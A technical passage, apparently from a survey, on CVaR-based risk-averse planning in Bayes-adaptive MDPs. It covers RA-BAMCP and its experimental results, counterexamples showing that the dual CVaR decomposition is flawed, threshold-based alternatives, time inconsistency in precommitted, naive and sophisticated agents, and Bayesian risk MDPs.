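Chow, Tamar and colleagues introduced this recursion for known MDPs in 2015. Rigter and colleagues claim in their Proposition 2 that the value of the game in a BAMDP equals the best achievable CVaR. The taxi example cannot test this claim because it has only one route.

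### The RA-BAMCP algorithm

Solving the game exactly is impractical because the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon and the adversary chooses from a continuous range of factors. Rigter and colleagues approximate the solution with Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RA-BAMCP), a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and uses most of its computation on the promising ones.

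The search tree has three kinds of node in alternating layers. At an agent node, the program picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N'}},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the average simulated return after that action, $N$ counts the visits to the node and $N'$ counts the visits to the branch. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. At an adversary node, the program subtracts this term and picks the set of factors with the lowest result. At a chance node it draws the next state from the changed probabilities. Rigter and colleagues set $c=2$.

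When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, a default policy plays out the rest of the episode, and the search updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the search returns the best action it has found and the adversary's best reply. The experiments used 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one.

An adversary node cannot list every possible set of factors, so progressive widening starts it with one set and adds another only when $N^{0.2}$ is at least the number already listed, where $N$ is the number of visits to the node. Even after 100,000 visits, a node holds only about ten sets, so the choice of sets matters. RA-BAMCP picks the first set at random and the rest by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of an untried set and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. It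 then adds the set for which the predicted value minus two standard deviations is lowest.

Rigter and colleagues tested this step by adding random sets instead, with twice as many simulations to keep computation comparable. On the car-navigation task described below, CVaR fell from 23.51 to 16.06 at a tail fraction of 0.03, but only from 27.76 to 26.84 at 0.2.

They also give a proof that the procedure will eventually try a nearly optimal set with high probability. The proof assumes that the true value function belongs to the class of functions the Gaussian process can represent, on the grounds that this class can approximate any continuous function. But the class can approximate functions it does not contain, so the proof has a gap. The ablation is better evidence that the step works.

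RA-BAMCP extends BAMCP, a risk-neutral tree search that Guez, Silver and Dayan published in 2012. BAMCP uses root sampling, which means it draws one model from the current posterior at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. This saves a great deal of computation because BAMCP never updates the posterior inside the tree. RA-BAMCP cannot skip these updates, because the adversary's factors are valid only if the new probabilities sum to 1, and checking this requires the averaged probabilities $T^+$ at that point in the tree. It therefore computes a posterior at every new chance node. This takes little computation for Beta and Dirichlet priors, where it means adding to a count, but Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out complex priors.

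### Results on betting and car navigation

The agent starts the betting game with 10 units of money and plays six rounds. In each round it can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units, if it has enough, and it wins or loses that amount. The return is the money left at the end. The prior on the chance of winning is Beta(10/11, 1/11), with a mean of 0.91. This prior has the weight of only one observation, so a single loss lowers the mean to 0.45.

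In the navigation task, a car crosses a road network and earns 80 for reaching its destination, minus the travel time. A stretch of road can be fast, medium or slow, with unknown probabilities for each road type:

| Road type | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Main road | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Street | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Lane | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The Dirichlet prior has counts of 1, 1 and 0.4, so the chance of a slow stretch is one in six. A highway stretch takes 4.25 on average, and a lane takes 7.2. After one slow stretch of highway, the highway average rises to 8.3, so lanes become faster on average.

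Rigter and colleagues ran each method for 2,000 episodes and drew the true model from the prior each time, so the results reflect both kinds of uncertainty. They compared RA-BAMCP with four other methods:

- BAMCP maximises the mean.
- "Value iteration, BAMDP" applies the recursion of Chow and colleagues to the whole BAMDP. It was too slow for the navigation task.
- "Value iteration, average MDP" applies the same recursion to a single MDP with the prior's average transition probabilities, so it ignores model uncertainty.
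- "Policy gradient" adjusts a policy's parameters to raise CVaR directly, and represents the belief by weights on 25 models sampled from the prior.

The number after each method is the tail fraction it optimised, and only the matching CVaR column is a fair test of it. Results for the betting game were:

| Method | CVaR at 0.03 | CVaR at 0.2 | Mean | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP, 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 17.9 |
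| Value iteration, BAMDP, 0.03 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8,620.5 |
| Value iteration, average MDP, 0.03 | 0.00 | 10.45 | 15.72 | 61.7 |
| Policy gradient, 0.03 | 2.90 | 10.57 | 27.34 | 4,639.3 |
| RA-BAMCP, 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 | 78.9 |
| Value iteration, BAMDP, 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.77 | 44.15 | 8,620.5 |
| Value iteration, average MDP, 0.2 | 0.00 | 19.33 | 39.86 | 61.7 |
| Policy gradient, 0.2 | 0.00 | 19.85 | 46.65 | 4,309.7 |
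| BAMCP | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 | 13.5 |

At a tail fraction of 0.03, RA-BAMCP almost always finished with its starting money, which means it hardly bet. Value iteration on the average MDP did bet, and it lost everything in the worst 3 per cent of episodes. In the average MDP, the chance of winning each round is 0.91, so the probability of six straight losses is one in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior it is 1.9 per cent, because one loss makes it likely that the agent is in a model where it keeps losing.

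The methods are much harder to tell apart at 0.2. The standard errors are about 1, so the differences between the four risk-averse methods could be noise. RA-BAMCP's lead over risk-neutral BAMCP is only about two standard errors.

Results for car navigation were:

| Method | CVaR at 0.03 | CVaR at 0.2 | Mean | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP, 0.03 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 | 255.7 |
| Value iteration, average MDP, 0.03 | 20.65 | 26.11 | 30.13 | 96.6 |
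| Policy gradient, 0.03 | 23.92 | 25.38 | 28.97 | 37,232.6 |
| RA-BAMCP, 0.2 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 | 205.1 |
| Value iteration, average MDP, 0.2 | 4.20 | 20.42 | 36.64 | 96.6 |
| Policy gradient, 0.2 | 10.05 | 24.70 | 49.67 | 36,686.1 |
| BAMCP | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 | 74.4 |

RA-BAMCP clearly leads here at the 0.2 level. Its mean return is about 12 points lower than BAMCP's, but its average over the worst fifth of episodes is 6 points higher. At 0.03, policy gradient did slightly better than RA-BAMCP, with 23.92 against 23.51. But policy gradient was unreliable. It did poorly at 0.03 in the betting game and at 0.2 here, which Rigter and colleagues attribute to local optima.

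The times for the two tree searches are average planning times per episode, while those for policy gradient and value iteration are for computation done only once. On the navigation task at a CVaR level of 0.03, RA-BAMCP would have used more total computing time than policy gradient after about 146 episodes.

### Where the recursion goes wrong

The decomposition behind the game fails once the agent has a choice of actions. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a one-step counterexample with a tail fraction of 0.5. A fair coin flip determines whether the agent receives 10 or chooses between a safe option and a gamble. The safe option yields 0, while the gamble yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

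With the safe option, the agent gets 0 in the worst half of cases, so CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the loss of 50, which has probability 0.2, and a return of 10 for the remaining probability of 0.3, so CVaR is $(0.2(-50) + 0.3(10))/0.5 = -14$. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

To see why, let $q$ be the probability that the adversary assigns to the state with the choice. With these numbers, $y$ also equals $q$ in that state. The gamble's CVaR there is negative when $q$ is below 0.6 and positive when $q$ is above it, so the recursion has the agent play safe in the first case and gamble in the second. Playing safe gives a total value of $10(1-q)$, which falls as $q$ rises. Gambling gives $90q - 50$ when $q$ is above 0.6, which rises with $q$. The adversary therefore minimizes the value by choosing $q = 0.6$, where both expressions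 equal 4.

A real agent cannot switch in this way. It must use one action in that state, because nothing it observes there reveals the adversary's $q$. Playing safe has a worst-case value of 0, at $q=1$, and gambling has a worst-case value of −14, at $q=0.4$. The correct calculation fixes the policy before finding the worst $q$, whereas the recursion lets the agent react to $q$. This reverses the order of the maximum and the minimum, which can raise the value but never lower it. The recursion also gives both actions the same value at $q=0.6$, so an arbitrary tie-break determines whether the agent gets a CVaR of 0 or −14.

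Dividing $y$ more finely does not help, since the calculation above is exact. More simulations would not help RA-BAMCP either, because its tree has a separate branch for each set of factors and lets the agent choose a different action in each. The decomposition is valid for a fixed policy, which Hau and colleagues suspect is why others missed the error. They also show that a similar decomposition works for value at risk, where both steps are maximisations and their order does not matter.

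Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, explain the failure in terms of the tail fractions that the recursion assigns along the way. They analyse another example from Hau and colleagues, in which the recursion misses the best action however it breaks ties. The starting tail fraction is again 0.5. A fair coin leads either to a payment of 200 or to a state with three actions:

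- Action 1 is the one the recursion prefers when $y$ is above 0.5.
- Action 2 pays 0 for certain, and the recursion takes it when $y$ is 0.5 or less.
- Action 3 pays −100 or 400 with equal probability.

The recursion leaves the coin's odds unchanged, reaches the choice with $y=0.5$, selects action 2 and computes a value of 100. The true CVaR of action 2 is 0, because the return is 0 in all of the worst half of cases. Action 3 would have achieved a CVaR of 50. At $y=0.5$, the recursion gives actions 1 and 2 the same value but values action 3 at −100, so no tie-break would select action 3.

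The recursion's value is correct only if three conditions hold: the values of $y$ produce the true worst-case reweighting of whole histories, they average correctly at each step, and the policy chooses the action being evaluated at the assigned $y$. In the true worst case for action 2, the state where the choice is made is reached with certainty, which requires $y=1$ there. But the policy takes action 1 at $y=1$, so no value of $y$ satisfies all three conditions, and the adversary in the recursion cannot reach the true worst case.

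Godbout and Durand prove that an error arises exactly when these conditions conflict, and that the recursion's value is never below the policy's true CVaR. Searching for the highest value can therefore favour policies whose CVaR the recursion overstates. They also prove that no single rule based on the state and $y$ can be optimal for every starting tail fraction. In the same example, starting fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the choice with $y=0.5$, but the best action is different for each.

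### What this means for the Bayes-adaptive version

Hau and colleagues include the Bayes-adaptive algorithm among those whose claimed optimality they refute. Their example uses a known MDP, which is a BAMDP whose prior gives one model probability 1. The error also occurs with nontrivial priors, as a variant inferred from their example shows. Suppose there are two equally likely models, one of which always leads to the payment of 10 and the other to the choice between playing safe and gambling. The averaged transition probabilities are those of the fair coin, so the recursion again gives 4, although the best achievable value is 0.

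The supplement to the 2021 paper contains a proof of the Bayesian extension, although Hau and colleagues describe the extension as made without proof. The proof treats the agent's action as a function of the history alone, but in the game the action can also depend on $y$, which lets the agent react to the adversary.

The experimental scores do not rely on the faulty proposition, because Rigter and colleagues measured them from the returns of simulated episodes. RA-BAMCP's CVaR of 27.76 on the navigation task is therefore still valid. However, the experiments no longer show how close the algorithm came to the optimum. Rigter and colleagues called its betting results near-optimal because they were close to those of value iteration on the BAMDP, but that method uses the same recursion. Proposition 1 still holds for a fixed policy if its factors can depend on the history, and so does the claim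 that the objective guards against both kinds of uncertainty.

### Tracking a threshold instead

A sound method starts from the threshold form of CVaR due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\max_\pi \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z^\pi) = \max_u \Big\{ u - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\max(u - Z^\pi, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

Choosing the threshold $u$ and choosing the policy are both maximisations of the same quantity, so their order is irrelevant. For a fixed $u$, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below $u$. To do this it keeps track of $w$, the amount it still needs to reach the threshold. This starts at $u$ and falls by each reward received. The smallest expected shortfall satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation,

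$$W(s,h,w) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T^+(s')\,W\big(s',h',w-R(s,a)\big),$$

with $W = \max(w,0)$ at the end of the episode.

Bäuerle and Ott developed this approach for known MDPs in 2011, in the paper that the betting game comes from. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar enlarged state when the agent cannot observe part of the environment. Their setting is relevant because a BAMDP is a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part is the true model, as Rigter (2022) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Hau and colleagues confirm that methods tracking accumulated reward avoid the error in the recursion on $y$.

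In the example with the payment of 10, playing safe never falls short of a threshold of 0, so its value at that threshold is 0. The gamble has an expected shortfall of 10 there and a value of −20. At a threshold of 100, the gamble is the better choice, but its value is only −50. No threshold gives a value above 0, so the method correctly finds that the optimal value is 0 and that playing safe achieves it.

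The drawback is an extra state variable, $w$, with no natural bounds. Its range depends on the units of reward and the length of the episode, whereas $y$ always lies between 0 and 1, so one grid for $y$ can serve every problem. Godbout and Durand regard this as the main practical appeal of the recursion on $y$. The tail fraction $\alpha$ does not appear in the equation for $W$, so a table of $W$ for all thresholds serves every $\alpha$, and only the search for the best $u$ has to be repeated. This contradicts their other claim, that the threshold method solves for only one tail fraction at a time.

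Finding the exact optimum for the betting game would take little computation. The final sum is a whole number from 0 to 70, and the best threshold is always one of the possible returns, so it would be enough to solve 71 ordinary planning problems over money, rounds, wins and losses. The optimum would be a proper benchmark for the scores of 20.09 and 20.77.

For larger problems, the threshold form also removes the obstacle to root sampling. With $u$ fixed there is no adversary, and the objective is a plain expectation over models and histories, which BAMCP already estimates. Each history also determines the reward collected so far, so the search tree needs no additional variable. Rigter and colleagues did not try combining the threshold form with BAMCP. Doing so would also require a search over $u$, and the estimates would be noisy at small tail fractions. At a tail fraction of 0.03, for example,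 only about 3 per cent of episodes simulated under the best policy return less than the best threshold, and the rest contribute zero to the estimate.

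## Why a plan can change when beliefs are updated

The threshold form of CVaR gives a sound way to find the plan with the highest CVaR at the start of an episode. But after the agent makes an observation, the same risk measure applied to its new posterior may rank the remaining options differently, so that the rest of the original plan no longer ranks highest.

Let $h$ be any history that can occur under a plan $\pi$, and let $\rho(Z|h)$ be the risk measure applied to the total return given $h$, after a Bayesian update. An objective is time-consistent if every plan that maximises $\rho(Z)$ at the start also maximises $\rho(Z|h)$ at every such $h$, among all ways of continuing from $h$. Lin and colleagues use essentially this definition for agents that update a posterior. The definition assumes that the agent applies the same measure, with the same tail fraction, before and after observing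 $h$.

### A reversal caused by learning

Suppose four models, G1, G2, B1 and B2, are equally likely. Before acting, the agent observes the letter of the true model but not the number. If the letter is G, the return is 12 whatever the agent does. If it is B, the agent chooses between a certain return of 3 and a gamble that returns 10 in B1 and 0 in B2. The risk measure is CVaR over models with a tail fraction of 0.5.

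| Plan for B | G1 | G2 | B1 | B2 | CVaR at the start | CVaR after signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 12 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sure 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At the start, the agent plans to gamble, but if the signal is B, it takes the sure 3 instead. The agent knew from the beginning that it might see B and what its posterior would then be. The models themselves contain no randomness, so learning alone causes the reversal.

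Before the signal, B1 and B2 are the worst half of the models under either plan. CVaR gives them equal weight, so when the agent first plans, it is risk-neutral within B and compares an average of 5 with a sure 3. After the signal, only B1 and B2 remain, and the worst half is now B2 alone, which was only the worst quarter of the original models. Applying the same tail fraction again therefore makes the agent more cautious within B than it was when it first planned.

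The reversal happens at every tail fraction between about 0.36 and 0.71, not just at 0.5. A more cautious agent takes the sure 3 both in its plan and after the signal, and a less cautious one gambles both times.

The same effect can occur when the probabilities are known. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent that uses CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.1 receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a second choice. It can then take 0 or accept a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and the plan to take 0 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent plans to gamble. At the second choice, the CVaRs are −2 and 0, so it takes 0 instead. The agent has learned the outcome of a chance event rather than which model is true, but the arithmetic is the same.

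### A different tail fraction in each branch

The dual form of CVaR shows how to keep the original plan. The adversary doubles the probability of signal B from 0.5 to 1, the largest increase allowed. As with the taxi's traffic bulletin, the agent multiplies its original tail fraction by the adversary's factor to get the tail fraction for the rest of the episode, which is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ after B and $0.5 \times 0 = 0$ after G. At a tail fraction of 1, the agent compares plain averages, 5 against 3, and gambles as planned. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the tail fraction rises from 0.1 to 1 at the second choice, which also restores the plan.

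The threshold form of CVaR also explains the reversal, which comes entirely from choosing the threshold again. A best threshold for the initial plan is 10. After signal B, the gamble falls short of 10 by 5 on average and the sure option falls short by 7, so an agent that keeps its threshold gambles. An agent that recomputes CVaR from scratch changes its threshold to 3. The sure option never falls short of 3 and the gamble falls short by 1.5 on average, so this agent takes the sure option.

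Branch-dependent tail fractions make an agent bolder after bad news and more cautious after good news. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, illustrate this with a process that has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step before it reaches a reward of 1. Surviving a step changes the tail fraction from $\alpha$ to $(\alpha-0.05)/0.95$, so a fraction that starts at 0.3 falls to 0.26 and then to 0.22. In their simulation of a walk past a lava pit, the agent that adjusted its tail fraction took a riskier route early on, then kept further from the pit after passing the first dangers. They describe this as the reverse of the "house money" effect, in which gamblers take more risks with money they have just won.

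These fractions describe an optimal plan that has already been found. Choosing actions by a recursion over the fractions can lead to the wrong plan, as Hau and colleagues' counterexamples show. On the four-model problem, the recursion happens to give the right value, 5.

### Precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents

An agent with an inconsistent objective can respond in several ways. A precommitted agent follows its initial plan even if it later prefers a different one. A naive agent makes a new plan at every step, choosing the best one by its current criterion and wrongly assuming that it will follow it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account when choosing its present action. Gagne and Dayan's "fixed" agent, which applies the same tail fraction at every stage, is naive in this sense.

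In the problem as stated, the naive and sophisticated agents behave the same way, because both take the guaranteed 3 after B and neither has an earlier decision to make. Now suppose the agent can leave before the signal with a guaranteed return of 4.

| Agent | Before the signal | After signal B | CVaR at the start of what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Stays | Gambles | 5 |
| Naive | Stays, expecting 5 | Takes 3 | 3 |
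| Sophisticated | Leaves with 4 | – | 4 |

The naive agent does worst by the measure it started with, because it turned down 4 for the sake of a plan it didn't carry out. The sophisticated agent avoids this mistake but can't get the 5. It would give up as much as 1 unit of reward for a device that forced it to gamble, and it might even give up some reward to avoid seeing the signal.

The naive agent can also lose for certain, whichever model is true. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) shows this with a traveller who can go from A to C through either of two junctions, B or B′. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2, and the traveller finds out which on reaching either junction. The return is minus the travel time and the tail fraction is 0.2, so CVaR is minus the average travel time in the slowest fifth of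 cases.

| Route | Minutes, normal | Minutes, busy | Average of slowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| A–B′–C | 70 | 80, or 160 with probability 0.2 | 96 |
| A–B′–B–C | 65 | 125 | 125 |
| A–B′, then via B if normal, direct if busy | 65 | 80, or 160 with probability 0.2 | 96 |

At departure, the slowest fifth of cases consists of the busy days. The best plans therefore go to B′ and take the direct road from there if traffic is busy, for an average of 96 minutes. On a busy day, however, the traveller at B′ judges the roads by the slowest fifth of busy days. The direct road then counts as 150 further minutes, while the detour through B is certain to take 115, so the traveller takes the detour. The detour is also better on a normal day, at 55 minutes against 60.

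So the naive traveller always takes A–B′–B–C, which is 5 minutes slower than A–B–C in either kind of traffic. A precommitted traveller achieves the planned 96. A sophisticated traveller foresees the detour and goes straight through B, with a value of 120 instead of 125.

Osogami and Morimura show the same loss for a traveller who minimises average travel time while keeping its variance within 360. At departure, the plan with the branch at B′ has a variance of 358.5. On a busy day, however, the direct road has a variance of 1,124, so the traveller must take the detour to stay within the limit. These examples show that a guaranteed loss is possible, but not how often optimal plans change in real tasks or how large the resulting losses are.

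### Squander or save

A constraint can cause inconsistency even if the objective and the constraint are both plain expectations. The best-known example goes back to Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and Chow and Pavone's *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) gives a numerical version. A person wins a lottery with probability 0.1, and then either squanders their money or saves it. They want to maximize expected satisfaction while keeping the probability of bankruptcy at most 0.3.

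| Lottery | Satisfaction if squandering | Bankruptcy if squandering | Satisfaction if saving | Bankruptcy if saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 50 | 1 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | 20 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.2 |

The best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its probability of bankruptcy is $0.1(1)+0.9(0.2)=0.28$, and its expected satisfaction is 14. After a win, squandering makes bankruptcy certain, which breaks the limit of 0.3, so a naive person saves. Their expected satisfaction is then only 12. The plan was acceptable at the start because a win was unlikely, but that reason no longer applies once the win has happened.

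Chow and Pavone's remedy gives each outcome its own limit, provided that the probability-weighted average of the limits is at most 0.3. Limits of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss meet this condition, with an average of 0.28. They preserve the plan, much as branch-dependent tail fractions do for CVaR, and give a satisfaction of 14. Chow and Pavone report that their method chooses saving in both cases, for a satisfaction of 12, but this is an arithmetical slip.

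Osogami and Morimura propose imposing the original limit of 0.3 in every state the person might reach. This rules out any plan to squander after a win, so the person plans to save and does save, but gives up the 2 units of satisfaction. More generally, they prove that an optimal plan stays optimal if the objective is consistent and a plan that satisfies the constraint can never violate it later. Haviv proposes a similar solution, constraining each realised path instead of the average over paths.

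### Which objectives are consistent

The expectation is consistent because it splits by observation:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[Z|o].$$

A choice the agent makes after observing $o$ affects only one term of the sum. The best choice is therefore the same before and after the observation, and it doesn't depend on what would have happened in the other branches.

The same argument works for the entropic measure of the total return. Maximising it means minimising $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta Z}]$, which is again a sum over observations. Rewards the agent has already received multiply the remaining terms by a constant, so they don't change the ranking. In the four-model problem, an agent with $\beta=0.1$ values the gamble at 3.8 and takes it, both when it plans and after it sees the signal. Osogami and Morimura note that expected utility is consistent in general, as long as the state records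 the reward collected so far. Minimising the expected shortfall below a fixed threshold is one example.

The argument for the entropic measure fails under discounting. A discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks the next step's payoffs, so an agent planning one step ahead evaluates them as if its risk parameter were $\gamma\beta$. If the agent restarts the discounting when it reaches that step, the parameter returns to $\beta$ and the agent is more cautious. For example, an agent with $\beta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.8$ will have to choose between an even chance of 10 or 0 and a sure 3. One step earlier, it values the gamble at 3.2 before discounting and plans to take it. When it reaches the choice, it values the gamble at 2.8 and takes the 3.

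The worst case of the total return is time-consistent except when plans tie. Osogami and Morimura give an example with two equally likely states. In one the return is −4, and in the other the agent chooses between −2 and −1. Both plans have a worst case of −4, so both are optimal at the start, but choosing −2 is wrong once the agent reaches the second state. Planning backwards from the end avoids this problem because it selects −1 there. Chow and Pavone cite a proof that the expectation and the worst case are the only time-consistent coherent measures, which holds for the worst case subject to the exception for ties. The result doesn't cover the entropic measure, which isn't coherent.

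Epistemic objectives need more care. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply the exponential to each model's expected return instead of to the return itself, and the sum then no longer splits by observation:

$$\sum_m P(m)\,e^{-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[Z|m]} = \sum_m P(m)\prod_o e^{-\beta\,P(o|m)\,\mathbb{E}[Z|m,o]}.$$

Within each model, the terms for different observations are multiplied, so the effect of a choice after one observation depends on what the agent would have received after the others.

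The four-model problem doesn't reveal this, because each model fixes the return and the two exponential objectives coincide. Adding a coin toss does. Suppose that two models are equally likely and a fair coin, unrelated to the models, lands before the agent acts. After tails the agent receives 0 under model 1 and 10 under model 2. After heads it chooses between a sure 4 and option M, which pays 10 under model 1 and 0 under model 2. With $\beta=0.1$ the values are:

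| Choice after heads | Expected return, model 1 | Expected return, model 2 | Value at the start | Value after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Sure 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.2 | 4 |

At the start, M is a hedge because it pays well under the model in which tails pays badly, and the expected return is 5 under both models. After heads, the tails payoff is no longer possible, so M no longer hedges anything and the agent switches to the sure 4. The posterior is unchanged, because the coin toss gives no information about the models. Taking the worst expected return over models produces the same reversal. Planning to choose M scores 5 at the start, against 2 for planning to take the sure 4, but after heads M scores 0 against 4. The worst case is therefore consistent when it is taken over possible returns, but not when it is taken over models.

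*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) preserves the plan by changing how the agent updates. For the smooth ambiguity model, which includes this exponential objective, it identifies the only dynamically consistent rule within a large class of reweightings of Bayes' rule. In the coin example, the agent would keep to M if its belief in model 1 after heads were above about 0.52 instead of 0.5. But a fair coin provides no evidence for model 1, so the adjusted weights no longer estimate which model is true.

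### Is inconsistency a defect?

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) make consistency an axiom. Their agent holds a set of probability distributions, values each plan by its lowest expected value over the set, and updates every distribution by Bayes' rule. They show that the set must then be "rectangular", meaning that if you combine any probabilities it allows for the next observation with any beliefs it allows afterwards, the resulting distribution is also in the set.

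The set behind CVaR fails this test in the four-model problem. It contains a distribution that makes signal B certain, and another that makes B2 certain if the signal is B. It doesn't contain their combination, which makes B2 certain from the start, because that would multiply B2's probability by 4 and the limit is 2. Adding the missing distributions makes the gamble worth 0 from the start, so the agent plans to take the sure 3 and does take it. The agent is then consistent, but it gives up a plan that its original measure valued at 5. Applying CVaR afresh at every step has the same effect here.

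Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead hold that such behaviour counts against the preferences that lead to it, and they add aversion to information to the sunk-cost problem in their urn example. They criticise ambiguity aversion, but the same problems arise for CVaR. A sophisticated agent may refuse information, as the four-model problem suggests. A precommitted agent lets irrelevant facts affect its choice. If the return under G is 1 instead of 12, the gamble's CVaR at the start is 0.5 and the sure option's is 1, so the agent plans to take the 3. Its action after signal B therefore depends on a payoff that it knows it can't receive. Osogami and Morimura quote a textbook definition of time consistency that excludes such dependence on scenarios that can no longer happen.

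Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these consequences are natural trade-offs under ambiguity. An agent that turns down free information is weighing the value of that information against that of commitment. In the four-model problem without the early exit, the signal lowers a sophisticated agent's value from 5 to 3 only because the agent cannot commit to the gamble before the signal arrives. Nehring defends robust choices along similar lines. Neither reply justifies the behaviour of the naive agent, which gets a worse result in every kind of traffic and gains nothing in return.

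Another response is to question whether a plan has to remain optimal for the same problem, as Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) do in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. They show that in a constrained MDP, the optimal policy stays optimal at every reachable state for a problem with a modified constraint, and they consider this a reasonable reading of Bellman's principle. By that standard, a precommitted CVaR agent with a tail fraction of 1 after signal B is consistent. This removes the contradiction, but the only reason it gives the agent to adopt the modified problem is to keep to its original plan.

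Osogami and Morimura point out that two agents can be in the same state, with the same knowledge and the same objective, and still act differently because one of them began earlier. For a Bayesian agent, the timing of an observation therefore matters as well as its content. If the agent saw signal B yesterday and its episode begins today, it applies the tail fraction of 0.5 to B1 and B2 and takes the sure 3. If the same signal arrives just after the episode begins, the agent gambles, even though its posterior is the same.

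Precommitting to a plan also preserves any flaws in the original objective. Chow and Pavone describe a process whose first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and whose second stage costs 10. If the agent has to keep the variance of the total below 25, its best plan is to incur an unnecessary 10 in the second stage whenever the first costs 0, so that the total is always 20. CVaR never rates this plan as better than one without the extra cost, because it satisfies the monotonicity axiom.

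A computer program can precommit more easily than a person, since it only has to store its threshold and the reward collected so far. Precommitment is reasonable for a single taxi journey, where the passenger cares about the total time and the departure is a natural starting point. It is harder to justify for an agent that operates for years and keeps learning, because someone has to choose when its episode began, and that choice affects how the agent acts.

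## Applying the risk measure again at every step

A precommitted agent keeps its plan by storing a threshold or a changing tail fraction. An agent can also avoid abandoning its plan by applying the same risk measure at every step, to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows, and planning backwards from the end. Lin and colleagues built the Bayesian risk MDP (BR-MDP) on such a nested objective. The BR-MDP applies a risk measure to the posterior over models and takes a plain expectation over chance events within each model.

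### From one decision to many

BR-MDPs extend a method for single decisions, which Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, call Bayesian risk optimisation. Someone chooses $x$, and the reward $r(x,\xi)$ then depends on a random outcome $\xi$, such as customer demand. The distribution of $\xi$ is unknown, and each candidate for it is a model $m$. With $\mu$ for the posterior over models, the method solves

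$$\max_x\ \rho_{m\sim\mu}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,\xi)\,|\,m]\big),$$

which is the epistemic objective for a single step.

Wu and colleagues show that when the risk measure is CVaR and the number $n$ of data points is large, this value is close to the posterior mean reward minus $k\,\sigma_x/\sqrt n$. Here $\sigma_x$ measures how hard the expected reward of $x$ is to estimate, and $k$ depends only on the tail fraction. At a tail fraction of 0.05, $k$ is about 2.06, so the deduction is roughly half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The deduction shrinks as data accumulate, without any retuning.

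To extend this to $T$ steps, Lin and colleagues assume that the next state follows a known rule $s'=g(s,a,\xi)$, so only the distribution of $\xi$ is unknown. In a warehouse, for example, tomorrow's stock follows from today's stock, the order and the demand. After each outcome the agent updates its posterior from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ by Bayes' rule. The objective applies the one-step method inside itself, each time with the posterior of that step:

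$$\rho_{m_0\sim\mu_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi_0|m_0}\Big[r_0+\rho_{m_1\sim\mu_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi_1|m_1}\big[r_1+\cdots\big]\Big].$$

The corresponding Bellman equation uses the state and the posterior together, as in a BAMDP:

$$V_t(s,\mu)=\max_a\ \rho_{m\sim\mu}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r_t(s,a,\xi)+V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\,\big|\,m\big]\Big).$$

If $\rho$ is the mean, this is the ordinary Bayes-adaptive equation. With any other risk measure, a plan found by working backwards remains optimal by the agent's criterion after every observation, because the calculation already applies that criterion at each later step.

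### A fresh model at every step

The nested objective contains a separate model $m_t$ for every step, so the risk measure can emphasise a different model each time. Wang and Zhou (2025) state in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a version with a fixed posterior, the parameters at successive steps are independent draws from one distribution. But the true model is the same at every step, so the objective can penalise the same uncertainty several times.

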